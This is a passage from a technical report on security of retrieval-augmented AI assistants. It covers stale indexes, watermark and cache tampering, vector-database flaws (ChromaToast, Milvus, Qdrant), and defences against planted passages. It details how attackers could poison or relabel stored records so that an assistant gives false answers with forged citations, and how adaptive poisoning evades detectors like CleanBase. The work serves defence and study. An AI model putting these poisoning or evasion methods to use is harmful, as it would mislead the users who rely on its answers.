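| The whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

These periods are short, so an attacker would have to know roughly when the victim would ask. The false figures can last much longer if someone saves Copilot's answer as a new document, because Copilot then indexes that document too. Deleting the original report wouldn't remove the new document.

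RoyChowdhury and colleagues also warn that if an owner shares a confidential file by mistake and quickly restricts it again, Copilot might index the file while it is shared and later reveal its contents. Their timings cover only deleted documents and deleted text, so they don't show how long such a file would stay exposed after its permissions are withdrawn.

They trace the problem to periodic indexing. Copilot searches an indexed copy of the documents because checking every document for changes each time a user asks a question would be slower and need more computing power. They consider some delay acceptable for public documents or non-binding advice.

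Mandy (2024) reports that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at the DEF CON security conference. Mandy mentions no resulting change to Copilot but lists precautions for customers, such as limiting who can upload documents. According to the project's website, *ConfusedPilot*, the problem also occurred in RAG systems built on other models.

### Private repositories in Copilot

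*Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, describes stale copies that lasted far longer. One of Lasso's own GitHub repositories had briefly been public by mistake. After Lasso made it private, GitHub showed outsiders an error page, but Microsoft's Copilot still returned the repository's contents because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved the pages while they were public.

Lasso then listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which ones outsiders could no longer open, and searched Bing's cache for copies of them. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. Lasso didn't report asking Copilot about each repository, so these counts measure how much was available to leak, not how much Copilot revealed.

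Lasso reported the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it as low severity and called the caching acceptable. But it removed the links to saved pages from Bing in December, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, and in January it closed public access to the site that held those pages, according to a statement by Lasso (2025).

The change stopped people from opening the saved pages but didn't stop Copilot from reading them. On 14 January 2025, after the change, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. Owners also lost an easy way to see what Bing had kept. This is evidence from a real product that deleted and newly private content can appear in AI answers, although the source was a web search cache rather than a company's knowledge base. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace exposed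 keys, which works even if a copy of the old key is never deleted.

### When permissions change but the text doesn't

Changing who may read a file often leaves its modification time unchanged, so a request for files changed since a given time skips it and the index keeps the old access list. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a filter that checks each user's identity and groups during the search, but it relies on permissions copied during indexing. According to Microsoft's indexing guide, a permission change at the source doesn't affect search results until the customer reloads or updates the affected documents.

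Suppose the index's stored access list for the salary spreadsheet contains the group "all staff". The search filter looks up each user's current group memberships but compares them with this stored list. If the manager removes "all staff" from the file's permissions, everyone in the group can still retrieve the spreadsheet through the index. If an employee leaves the company and loses membership of the group, the next search should exclude them.

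Microsoft (2026) lists "stale permissions" as a limitation of a similar design for SharePoint files. Copilot's connectors to outside systems had the same problem. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), they used to copy permission changes only during a full crawl of the source, which ran about once a day by default. Microsoft has since added more frequent updates that copy only the changes.

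### Tampering with the watermark

An attacker could create stale records by changing the watermark. Nguyen and colleagues describe a pipeline that saves the time of its last run, 2 p.m. on 10 November 2024, in a small text file. If someone sets the date back to 1 January, the next run retrieves every document changed in the past ten months. In their example, 1 per cent of a store's 10 million documents change each month, so that run would reload about 1 million.

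They predict that the store would hold 2 to 10 copies of each chunk. A single reload would add only one copy, and a pipeline with stable identifiers would add none because it would overwrite the existing records. The reload can't bring back an old policy that an editor has replaced, because the source returns its current text. It may also repair updates that earlier runs missed. Delay is the more certain damage. If the pipeline can process 50 documents a second, 1 million take 5.6 hours, and a new correction may have to wait behind them.

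Setting the watermark forward does the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues move it to 1 December and expect the pipeline never to read documents changed in the three weeks before that date. Whether this happens depends on how the pipeline saves its next watermark. Let *W* be the true watermark, *W*′ the later false one and *T* the time of the next run. If the pipeline saves *T* after every run, even when it finds nothing, it skips only changes made in the period

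(*W*, min(*W*′, *T*)]

With hourly runs, that is at most an hour of changes, because the next run replaces the false date with the current time. One of Nguyen and colleagues' entries describes a pipeline that saves the current time this way. The three-week gap occurs only if the pipeline never moves its watermark backwards, or if it saves the newest timestamp it has read and so keeps the false date when it finds no documents.

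A small change may suit an attacker better. Moving the watermark from 9:00 to 9:30, as in the refund example, hides one correction while later changes load normally.

The attacker needs write access to the state file, for example through the pipeline's server, its shared storage or an account that installs its updates. Someone with that access could often do more direct damage. Both forms of tampering are untested, like the rest of Nguyen and colleagues' list.

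Accidents can have the same effect. A pipeline that saves its new watermark before it finishes loading will skip documents if it then crashes. A pipeline can also miss changes from a slow transaction at the source if they are committed after the watermark has passed their timestamps. *FRAGATA* (2026), a search system for 20 years of support tickets at a supercomputing centre, moves its watermark only after every stage has succeeded, and it rereads a short period before the watermark. An overlap of *m* would also shrink the gap from tampering, since the next run would miss only changes up to *W*′ − *m*. With a 30-minute overlap, moving the watermark from 9:00 to 9:30 would hide no changes.

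Logs can help distinguish tampering from accidents. Each legitimate new watermark should match a run that finished around the same time. A change without a matching run may be an administrator's manual repair, but it needs an explanation.

An attacker can also exploit stale records without causing them. A customer who sees the wiki change at 9:20 could ask the assistant at 9:25 and save the reply promising 90 days. An employee who has just lost access to a file could ask about its contents before the index updates. In both cases the pipeline's fault is accidental but someone exploits it on purpose, so staff need to check users' questions as well as the pipeline's logs.

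### Cached answers

Some assistants save their answers so that they don't have to search and write again. A semantic cache stores each answer with the embedding of its question. It reuses the answer if the cosine similarity between the new question *q* and a stored question *c* is high enough:

cos(*q*, *c*) ≥ threshold

Nguyen and colleagues give 0.95 to 0.98 as the usual threshold. Suppose the assistant answers "90 days" at 10:02 on Monday morning, the pipeline loads the correction at 10:03, and the cache keeps answers for 24 hours. A customer who asks a similar question that afternoon still receives "90 days", even though the vector database contains only the correct policy. Comparing the database with the wiki would not reveal the error.

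A cached answer can also bypass permissions. If a manager asks about salaries and the cache reuses the answer for another employee, no search takes place, so no permission filter runs. To prevent this, the cache would have to store separate answers for groups of readers with different permissions.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest planting a false answer with an embedding close to several questions at once. Geometry limits how far one such entry can reach. If three questions have the same similarity *s* to each other, the best position is their average direction, where the similarity to each question is

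√((1 + 2*s*) / 3)

Reaching 0.95 requires an *s* of at least about 0.85. The questions must already be close to one another, so one false entry can't cover unrelated subjects. Choosing the embedding also requires write access to the cache.

In another variant, the attacker submits a question with a false answer, and other users who word the question slightly differently receive that answer. But an ordinary cache stores only what the assistant wrote, so the attacker must first get the assistant to give the false answer, for instance by asking during the short gap when an update has removed the real policy. The cache could then repeat that answer to every customer for a day. Nobody has tested this combination.

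A cache can store the identifiers and versions of the records used to produce each answer and discard the answer when one of them changes. This misses new documents that should change the answer, because they weren't among those records. Cached answers therefore also need to expire after a set time, and a shorter time means more searches and more model computation.

### Checking the store against its sources

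The most thorough check is reconciliation, a periodic comparison of everything in the source with everything in the store. If *S* is the set of document identifiers in the source and *K* the set in the store, then

missing documents = *S* \ *K*  deleted documents still stored = *K* \ *S*

where \ means "in the first set but not the second". For documents in both sets, the pipeline compares revision numbers and access lists. It doesn't use the watermark, so the comparison also finds changes that tampering or a failed run has hidden.

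Reconciliation needs only identifiers, versions and permissions, so it takes much less work than embedding everything again. Checking 100,000 pages takes 1,000 requests if the source lists 100 per request. A full rebuild costs far more and causes downtime, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. If a fault made the source return only half its list, the other half would look deleted, so a pipeline should stop and alert someone before it removes an unusually large share of the store.

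**Deletion events** let the pipeline remove stale records without waiting for the next comparison. The source either sends a message when someone deletes an item or keeps a log of deletions that the pipeline can read. Microsoft's change tracking for SQL databases can report deleted rows, but only for tables whose primary key is a single column. Messages can get lost, so a company still needs to run the comparison occasionally.

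Checking for changes more often replaces superseded records sooner, but it doesn't reveal deletions. In *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), a pipeline that checked every two seconds made new text searchable after 0.9 seconds on average and 2 seconds at most. It sent 1,800 times as many requests as an hourly check would. Heavy use of the RAG system slowed the older software on the same machine from 3.6 to 5.5 milliseconds per request.

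Permission checks at query time prevent leaks only if they run before the model receives the text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which fetching records first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of queries. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated bugs in a filter outside the database and found leaks in 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries, compared with none when the database applied the filter. The two percentages probably count different events, since the first concerns the order of the steps and the second faulty filters. Neither method helps if the stored access list is out of date.

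To get current permissions, the assistant has to query the source. If a search retrieves five records, that can add five requests per question. If the source is down, the assistant must either withhold the records or use the old permissions list. Microsoft strongly recommends searching SharePoint directly so that current permissions apply, but it charges separately for that service. According to Microsoft's description of its connector for Azure data storage, customers who keep a copy can refresh all its permissions without rereading the files.

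**Expiry dates** remove a record after a set time unless the pipeline confirms that it is still current. They work even when a deletion message gets lost or nobody notices a broken connector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests them for news and market data, which lose their value quickly. A refund policy may stay correct for years, so the pipeline would have to renew its expiry date each time it compares the record with the wiki. If the connector fails for longer than the expiry period, the assistant loses correct policies along with outdated ones. For salary files, that may be better than keeping outdated records, but a support assistant with no refund policy in its store is more likely to retrieve a customer's false ticket.

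## Direct access to the vector database

A customer's false ticket is at least labelled as a ticket, but an attacker who can write to the vector database can change that label without going through the connector, the parser or the duplicate filter.

### Changing one part of a record

A record's text, embedding and metadata are separate fields. A vector database generally stores whatever it receives in each, without checking that the embedding matches the text or that the metadata names the real source.

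Suppose the 180-day ticket is in the example company's store and scores 0.79 for the usual refund question. The attacker changes only its source label, from "support ticket" to "company wiki, Refund policy". The score stays the same because it depends on the embedding, but a system that ranks the wiki above tickets now moves the passage up. The passage appears in the prompt as company policy, and the assistant answers "180 days" with a citation to the refund page. An employee who follows the citation finds "30 days" there and may assume the model made up the figure, while a customer who can't open the wiki can't check the answer against it.

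The other fields allow different attacks:

| What the attacker changes | What the assistant does | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Source label of the 180-day ticket | Cites the wiki for "180 days" | Stored text with the cited page |
| Text of the 30-day chunk | Finds it as before and answers "180 days" | Stored text with the source |
| Embedding of the 30-day chunk | No longer finds it | Stored embedding with a new one computed from the text |
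| Access list of a salary record | Shows salaries to other employees | Access list with the source |

For example, reversing the sign of every number in the 30-day chunk's embedding changes its score from 0.94 to −0.94, but anyone who looks up the record still sees the right text. Recomputing the embedding exposes the reversed signs. Patil's tests showed that it would hardly reveal a changed figure in the text, which a hash of the text reveals immediately.

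A connector's signature protects only the fields it covers. If the connector signs only the text, an attacker can still relabel the ticket. Even a signature over every field doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the 30-day record and restoring the old 90-day one, which also has a valid signature. Write access also lets an attacker choose embeddings freely, as the Black-Hole attack requires.

### ChromaToast

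In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in the open-source vector database ChromaDB that could let an unauthenticated attacker take control of the server. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Tonglet (2026) explains that the server authenticated the client only after loading a model that the client had specified.

ChromaDB groups records into collections, and each collection can have its own embedding model. A client that creates a collection may name a model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Some models come with their own program code, and the client can also tell the server to run it. The attack has these steps:

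1. The attacker publishes a model that contains hostile code.
2. Without logging in, the attacker asks the server to create a collection that uses this model.
3. The server downloads the model and runs its code.
4. The server checks the attacker's login and rejects the request.

This looks like a failed request in the server's log, but the hostile code can already reach everything the server process can, including passwords, keys and the stored data. Tonglet doesn't report altering any records, but code with write access to the database's files could alter them.

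Checking the login before loading the model would block people without a login, but anyone with one could still make the server run a hostile model. In *CVE-2026-45829*, Lammerts (2026) therefore also proposes removing the option to run a model's code. Lammerts also describes a variant in which someone with a login puts the hostile model into a collection's saved settings. The model's code then runs on the computer of the next legitimate user whose software embeds text for that collection.

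The flaw affects only ChromaDB's Python server, starting with version 1.0.0, and not the Rust server, which is now the default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the flaw a preliminary severity score of 10, the maximum.

Accounts of the disclosure differ on who reported the flaw first. Lammerts dates HiddenLayer's first report to 28 November 2025 and an acknowledgement from Chroma, the company behind the database, to 16 December. But HiddenLayer's timeline begins on 17 February 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, an independent researcher called Azraelxuemo reported the flaw in November and received no response. Lammerts probably treated the two reports as one.

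HiddenLayer tried again to reach the vendor on 24 February, on 5 March through an industry information-sharing group, and on 16 April, then went public on 18 May. A day later, Lammerts confirmed that version 1.5.9, the latest at the time, was still vulnerable. GitLab still listed no fix on 14 June, which appears to be the most recent public status. In June, HiddenLayer published another ChromaDB advisory, *SAI Security Advisory* (2026), which also reports no response from the vendor.

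### Flaws in Milvus and Qdrant

An attacker can tamper with data without running code on the server if the database accepts their commands. NVD's *CVE-2025-64513 Detail*, published in November 2025, describes a flaw in Milvus that let anyone bypass the login and gain full administrative access. The attacker could then read, modify or delete data with the database's ordinary commands, which would be enough to relabel the refund ticket. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. Milvus's developers fixed it in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5.

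Another Milvus flaw followed in 2026. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26190* explains that Milvus also offered its full set of commands, without a login, on a port meant for monitoring and management, so strangers could change data and manage credentials. The flaw scores 9.8. It is fixed in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, so a company that had upgraded only to 2.5.21 or 2.6.5 to fix the first flaw was still exposed to the second.

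A read-only login can also let a user write to files on the server. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail*, a user with read-only access to Qdrant could choose where the server wrote its log and so add text to other files. OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5. Qdrant fixed it in version 1.16.0.

### How many databases are exposed

Attackers can get into some databases without exploiting a flaw because the owners never switched on the login. The cloud security company Orca Security found such databases on several platforms, containing medical records, passwords and facial recognition data. One belonged to a support-ticket system much like the example company's. Customers had put passwords in their tickets, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to accounts on other services. Orca blames the default settings, since many vector databases begin as tools for a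 developer's own computer and ship with the login switched off.

Orca reports only reading these databases, but a database with its login turned off usually accepts changes from strangers too, so an attacker could have used the same access to plant or relabel a ticket. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes a similar find, a collection of documents about uranium mining that anyone on the internet could search. Neither company gives a total number of exposed databases.

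TrendAI Research counted 2,500 ChromaDB servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683 · Chromadb · Chromadb* (2026) reports more than 4,500 in May 2026, based on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The two counts may have used different methods, so they don't show that the number of exposed servers nearly doubled.

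Anyone on the internet can reach an exposed server, but it may still require a login or contain nothing of value. The security company UpGuard surveyed ChromaDB databases that allowed anonymous access and found that many had no meaningful data. However, 60 per cent had more than one collection, which suggests that someone had used them, and 32 per cent had at least five.

#### The 73 per cent figure

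Many reports on ChromaToast cite a figure of 73 per cent but define it differently. SecurityWeek gives it as the share of internet-accessible ChromaDB servers that are affected by the flaw, while CipherWatch's *ChromaDB CVSS 10.0 Pre-Auth RCE CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives it as the share of all ChromaDB servers that are exposed to the internet.

The figure comes from Tonglet, who searched for exposed servers with Shodan, another search engine for devices, and found that 73 per cent of them ran version 1.0.0 or later. CipherWatch's account is therefore wrong, because every server in the sample was exposed. SecurityWeek's is closer but too high, because the 73 per cent includes servers running the safe Rust version. Tonglet doesn't say what share was vulnerable, so 73 per cent is only an upper limit. If the same limit applied to FOFA's 4,500 servers, at most about 3,300 would be vulnerable.

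### Attacks and the Qdrant breach

Positive Technologies also states that attackers are actively exploiting ChromaToast, but it names no incident and gives no evidence. On 19 May, three days before the last update to that entry, Lammerts noted that the flaw wasn't in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The GCVE record for the first Milvus flaw lists exploitation as "none".

The clearest case of a real attack is a break-in at Qdrant's cloud service. Antipov (*Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, 2026) reports that the attackers got in at the end of November 2026 with stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate internal work. The credentials gave them administrative access to part of the system that manages the service, where they stole more credentials for the machines running customers' databases.

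Qdrant noticed suspicious activity on 3 December. That afternoon, a change to database credentials disrupted its web console and programming interface for 45 minutes. Antipov presents this disruption as continued interference by the attackers. Qdrant has since replaced the stolen credentials and restricted network access. It couldn't rule out that the attackers had copied customers' names and email addresses, because it didn't log who read them.

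Qdrant has not confirmed that anyone took data from customers' databases, and the number of affected organisations is unknown. The company told customers to replace their keys and look for unexpected changes in their databases. Customers can check for such changes properly only if they have a separate record of what the database should contain. On 6 December Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work to replace machines in one Azure region. The notice doesn't mention the break-in, so the two may be unrelated.

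The Qdrant case is evidence that a real attack reached the systems behind vector databases. None of these reports describes anyone altering records to change an AI system's answers. The flaws in ChromaDB and Milvus show that strangers could have gained the access needed to do this in real products, but the forged wiki citation is still hypothetical.

### Index, storage and replication tampering

An attacker can also spoil searches without editing any records, which makes the damage harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues list threats to a database's HNSW settings, its storage and the copying of data between its servers. They did not test these threats, so the effects below are inferences from how such databases work.

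**Index settings** control how thoroughly a search explores the HNSW graph. One sets the length of the shortlist that a search keeps while it follows the graph's links. Cutting the shortlist from 100 candidates to 5 makes searches faster, but they miss more of the records they should find. The attacker can't choose which records go missing, so this attack is better suited to sabotage than to promoting a false refund period. It requires permission to change the collection's settings or, if the database accepts the shortlist length with each query, control of the assistant's search code.

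**Storage volumes** are the disks that hold the records and the index. Someone who can write to them, such as a cloud administrator or an intruder on the same machine, bypasses the database's login and its log of commands. They could remove every link to the 30-day chunk in the index. The record would still have the right text and embedding, and looking it up by its identifier would work, but a search that follows the links would never reach it. Removing the links takes detailed knowledge of the file format. Replacing the whole disk with last month's copy is much easier, and would bring back the 90-day policy and any permissions the company has since withdrawn.

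Qdrant encrypts its cloud storage. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder gets in through the running server, which has to decrypt the data to answer searches.

**Replication** keeps copies of the records on several servers. Suppose three servers share the assistant's questions equally, and an attacker stops one from receiving updates just before the refund correction arrives. About a third of customers are then told "90 days". A member of staff who asks the assistant once has a two-in-three chance of getting the right answer. The chance of three correct answers in a row, which might convince them that nothing is wrong, is

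(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

The attacker needs an administrator's account or access to the network between the servers. At Milvus's default consistency level, a server that is an hour behind must wait for the missing updates before it answers, so customers would notice delays instead of old policies. At the "Eventually" level, it would answer at once with the old text. No consistency level helps if the attacker changes the records on one server while that server continues to receive updates.

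### Mixed embedding models

Searches can also fail if one store contains embeddings from two models. Each model maps text to vectors differently, so comparing a question embedded by one model with a record embedded by another produces a meaningless score.

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one but puts the first and third numbers in the opposite order. In the example with three-number embeddings, the 30-day chunk was (3, 1, 1) and scored 0.94 for the question (2, 1, 0). If the pipeline embeds the correction with the new model, the chunk becomes (1, 1, 3). The assistant still embeds questions with the old model, and the score falls to

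(2×1 + 1×1 + 0×3) / (√5 × √11) ≈ 0.40

The old 90-day chunk, if it is still in the store, keeps its score of 0.96.

Real models differ in far more complicated ways. If two models' embeddings point in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity averages zero and typically varies by only 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, that variation is 0.036, so records from the wrong model almost never outrank records from the right one. Many models produce embeddings that share a general direction, which would shift these scores but not make them meaningful.

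Databases usually reject an embedding of the wrong length, but many models produce embeddings of the same length, so a database can accept embeddings from a different model than the one used for its existing records. This mismatch is most likely to happen by accident, such as when an upgrade switches the pipeline to a new model before the old records have been embedded again. An attacker could cause the same damage by changing the model's name in the pipeline's settings. In ChromaDB, someone with a login might be able to do this through the saved settings that Lammerts describes, by naming a harmless model with the same embedding length instead of a hostile one. Nobody appears to have tested this.

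A company can prevent the mix-up by saving the embedding model's name and version with each record and rejecting records from any other model. To upgrade the model, it can re-embed the whole collection, then switch to the new collection and the new model for embedding questions in one atomic step.

### Access controls

**Network isolation** lets only the pipeline and the assistant connect to the database. Tonglet and Orca recommend it, and it would have kept strangers from reaching the flaws in ChromaDB and Milvus. Lammerts suggests a separate login check in front of ChromaDB, so that requests from strangers never reach the faulty code. Blocking the server's outgoing connections to Hugging Face also stops the simplest form of ChromaToast, though an attacker who can place files on the server could still load a hostile model from there. None of these measures would have stopped the attackers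 at Qdrant, who got in through the provider's management system.

**Separate read and write credentials** limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The assistant only needs to search, so its key shouldn't allow anyone to relabel a ticket. The pipeline's key has to allow changes and is best kept on a different machine. Qdrant's log-file flaw shows that a read-only key is safe only if the software enforces the restriction correctly.

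**Tenant separation** keeps customers of a shared database from reading or changing each other's records. Eric recommends removing the records a user isn't allowed to read before ranking the rest by similarity. If the system ranks everything first, other tenants' records can fill most of the top five, and filtering them out leaves the user with one or two results.

The filter also works only if it receives the identity of the tenant making the request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* describes a ChromaDB flaw in which an older interface passed empty values for the tenant and database to the permission check. A logged-in customer could therefore bypass the separation between tenants, and Red Hat rates the possible effect on data confidentiality and integrity as high for both. Giving each tenant a separate server avoids relying on this check but costs more to run.

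**Signed snapshots** are copies of the database, each taken at one moment. Staff can compare two snapshots and investigate every difference that didn't come from a pipeline run. The company signs each snapshot with a key that it keeps off the database server, so an intruder on that server can't alter the copy unnoticed. The signature should also cover the date, or an attacker could substitute an older snapshot whose signature is still valid.

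A signature doesn't show that the contents were sound when the company signed them. The attackers had access to Qdrant's systems for several days before anyone noticed, so a customer's snapshot from 1 December might already contain a change they made. The snapshot feature also needs protection. NVD's *CVE-2024-3078* records a flaw in Qdrant's snapshot interface that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Qdrant fixed the flaw in version 1.8.3.

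**Recall tests** reveal a damaged index. For each test question, the company runs the normal search and also a slow, exact search that compares the question with every record. If *A* is the set of records in the normal top-k and *E* the set in the exact one, then

recall = |*A* ∩ *E*| / *k*

A healthy index might average 98 per cent recall. If an attacker shortens the search's shortlist, the average will probably fall far enough for staff to notice, but it will hardly move if the attacker hides one record. For example, if 3 of 1,000 test questions concern refunds and each search returns five records, hiding the refund policy removes 3 of 5,000 results, and recall falls from 98 to 97.94 per cent.

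Another test picks stored records at random, searches with each one's own embedding and checks that the record comes back. If a fraction *p* of the records has become unreachable, *n* such checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of records are unreachable, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem. If only one record in 100,000 is unreachable, that chance falls to 0.3 per cent. A company should therefore also keep a short list of important questions, each paired with the record it must retrieve, and run all of them after every update.

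These tests compare the index with the stored embeddings, so they can't detect a changed embedding or a forged label. If someone has reversed the numbers in the 30-day chunk's embedding, the exact search misses the chunk too, and recall stays at 98 per cent. Running the list of important questions would reveal the change, because the refund page is listed as the expected result. To catch the relabelled ticket, the test would also have to compare the retrieved text with the wiki.

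## Limiting exposure and removing bad records

Comparing a new record with its source, looking for hidden text and checking its figures all take time. A company can keep each record out of searches until these checks are finished, but this also delays genuine corrections. If it makes the record searchable first and checks it afterwards, a false record can do harm in the meantime.

At the example company, automatic checks before release would add only a few seconds. That hardly matters for the refund correction made at 9:20, which already waits until ten o'clock for the hourly run. The delay matters more if a person has to approve each record, or if the assistant answers questions about something that changes by the minute, such as a service outage. The delay also grows when records arrive faster than the checker can handle them.

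### Measuring exposure

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues split exposure time into separate measures:

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted exposure, E_u | Searches can first return the record | Searches stop returning it as an unchecked record |
| Poisoning exposure, E_p | Searches can first return a malicious record | Searches stop returning it at all |
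| Hiding delay, δ_hide | The time allowed for checking runs out | Searches stop returning the record |

Suppose the 180-day ticket becomes searchable at 10:03 on Monday, and the checker wrongly approves it 20 seconds later. Its unvetted exposure is 20 seconds. If staff discover the mistake and hide the ticket at 10:03 on Thursday, its poisoning exposure is three days. A fast but error-prone checker can therefore reduce unvetted exposure while making poisoning exposure much longer.

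### A deadline for unchecked records

The protocol that Xu and colleagues propose makes new records searchable at once but limits how long they can stay that way without approval. Every record is in one of four states:

| State | Searchable? | How a record gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Yes | The pipeline has just loaded it |
| Trusted | Yes | The checker has approved it |
| Hidden | No | The deadline passed before the checker approved it |
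| Revoked | No | Someone withdrew it after approval |

With a time limit of 60 seconds, the refund correction would go through these steps:

1. At 10:03:00, the pipeline stores the correction as provisional and sets its deadline to 10:04:00.
2. The record joins the checker's queue. The checker approves it only if both its source and its content pass, because an insider can have a valid signing key.
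3. A separate program, the deadline scheduler, watches the clock. If the record is still provisional at 10:04:00, the scheduler hides it.
4. If the checker approves the record later, it goes straight from hidden to trusted.

A record can be provisional only once, so an attacker can't get a second unchecked minute for it. The attacker could still submit the same ticket as a new record each time the scheduler hides the previous one. Because the protocol limits only the exposure of each record, a company also needs to limit how many records one customer can create.

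The checker and the scheduler may try to change the same record at once, so each change is atomic and succeeds only if the record is still in the expected state. The checker must save its approval before the deadline. If it decides at 10:03:59.9 but saves the result at 10:04:00.1, the approval is late, and the record may briefly disappear from searches before it becomes trusted.

Xu and colleagues keep these states in a small database beside the vector database. The search first retrieves the nearest records, then drops any that are hidden or revoked, so it has to retrieve more than k to have enough left. If it retrieves α × k records and a fraction *h* of them are hidden, α × k × (1 − *h*) remain. The model receives fewer than k records if

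*h* > 1 − 1/α

A search that retrieves ten records in order to return the best five will return too few if more than five of the ten are hidden. In tests with 30 per cent of the store hidden, this happened in 0.7 per cent of searches when the hidden records were spread at random, but in 8 per cent when they were clustered by subject. A flood of false refund tickets would produce such a cluster. Retrieving four times as many records as needed eliminated the shortfall in these tests.

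### Deriving the bound

If T_p is the time limit, a record's deadline comes T_p after it first becomes searchable. An approval before the deadline ends the unvetted exposure within T_p. Without one, the scheduler acts at the deadline at the latest, and searches stop returning the record after the hiding delay. In either case,

E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide

This works only if the scheduler doesn't wait for the checker. In a simulated backlog, unchecked records stayed searchable for about as long as the time limit when the scheduler ran separately, but for 50 times the limit when it shared the checker's queue. An ordinary expiry date on each record would have the same weakness if the software enforcing it had to wait behind the checks. The scheduler also has to keep running, since nothing hides the records if it crashes.

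The same limit applies to exposure to poisoning only if the checker never approves the malicious record. Once it approves the 180-day ticket, the deadline no longer applies, and the ticket stays searchable until someone revokes it.

### Tests with a backlog

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 600 posts from old internet newsgroups, stored in Milvus Lite, a small version of Milvus. They planted English passages that repeated a target question and added confident filler. The passages reached the top five results for 75 to 88 per cent of the questions they were written for, 12 to 38 per cent of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions.

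The team then slowed the checker to create a backlog and counted how often searches returned a planted passage. The time limit was one second, and the figures are medians over five runs:

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | 42–49 |
| Show at once and check later, no deadline | 34 | 29–34 |
| Show at once and check later, with a deadline | 7 | 6–7 |
| Check before showing | 0 | 0 |

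The number of poisoned retrievals rose with the deadline, from 1 at 0.15 seconds to 14 at 2 seconds. When the checker kept up with new records, the deadline made no difference, and both policies that checked later had 3 poisoned retrievals. The deadline also did not weaken a planted passage while it was searchable. In a parallel test with artificial embeddings, planted passages displaced a fifth of the genuine results whenever they appeared, with or without a deadline.

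That parallel test also measured the effect on clean records. With a backlog, checking first delayed their appearance in searches by 6.3 seconds, while the deadline policy made them searchable within 3 milliseconds. But under the deadline policy, all six clean records in each run then disappeared from searches because their deadline passed before the checker reached them. Most came back after approval, with a median gap of 5.3 seconds.

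Like other gaps during an update, this one could leave the assistant with no refund policy to retrieve. Keeping the 90-day version searchable until the checker approves the correction would prevent that, but it would also lead to a few more outdated answers.

The protocol allows a different time limit for each record, depending on its risk, so a company can set a different policy for each source. The example company could make wiki pages searchable immediately but check tickets first, since customers can write tickets and nobody needs a new ticket to be searchable within seconds.

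These were small laboratory tests on a single machine. They stopped after the search step, so they don't show how many false answers a model would have given. A separate speed test used 100,000 embeddings, but about 98,000 of those were artificial.

### How good the checker has to be

The comparison of policies used a perfect checker for every decision. When Xu and colleagues made the checker wrongly approve one, two or three planted passages, the deadline policy's count rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively.

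They also built a real detector. Because the planted passages repeat themselves, it measures how similar the two halves of a passage are. It also measures how far the passage lies from its ten nearest neighbours from other sources. It caught 125 of 128 passages written by the method it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 from an attack that added natural text to disguise its passages. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean passages, or 20 per cent. If the example company loaded 1,000 clean records a day and staff took two minutes to review each refusal, reviewing the false alarms would take nearly seven hours a day.

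The team replayed the detector's decisions on 300 new records. The detector had wrongly approved 38 planted passages, and all 38 were still searchable at the end under every policy, including checking first. Checking first therefore blocks only the planted passages that the detector recognises.

Other detectors have similar gaps. According to Mu and colleagues, perplexity screening often misses fluent false text at this stage too. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five signals, including command-like phrases, odd formatting and contradictions between documents, but by design it can't detect a changed value in otherwise normal text, such as an edit from 30 days to 180.

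Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for groups of planted texts instead of judging each text alone. Their method links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only unusually strong links. With μ as the average similarity of the links and σ as their standard deviation, a link must exceed

μ + 2.5σ

The method then flags every set of three or more documents that are all linked to each other. Averaged over six collections, it compared with two detectors of hostile instructions as follows:

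| Detector | Clean documents flagged | PoisonedRAG missed, question copied | PoisonedRAG missed, opening words optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

An attacker who knew how CleanBase worked and had full access to the system's components could make the planted texts less alike, and CleanBase then missed 96.1 per cent of them. Without any defence, this change cut the attack's success rate from 49 to 39 per cent, but CleanBase lowered it further only to 37 per cent. One or two false tickets would also escape detection, because they can't form a group of three.

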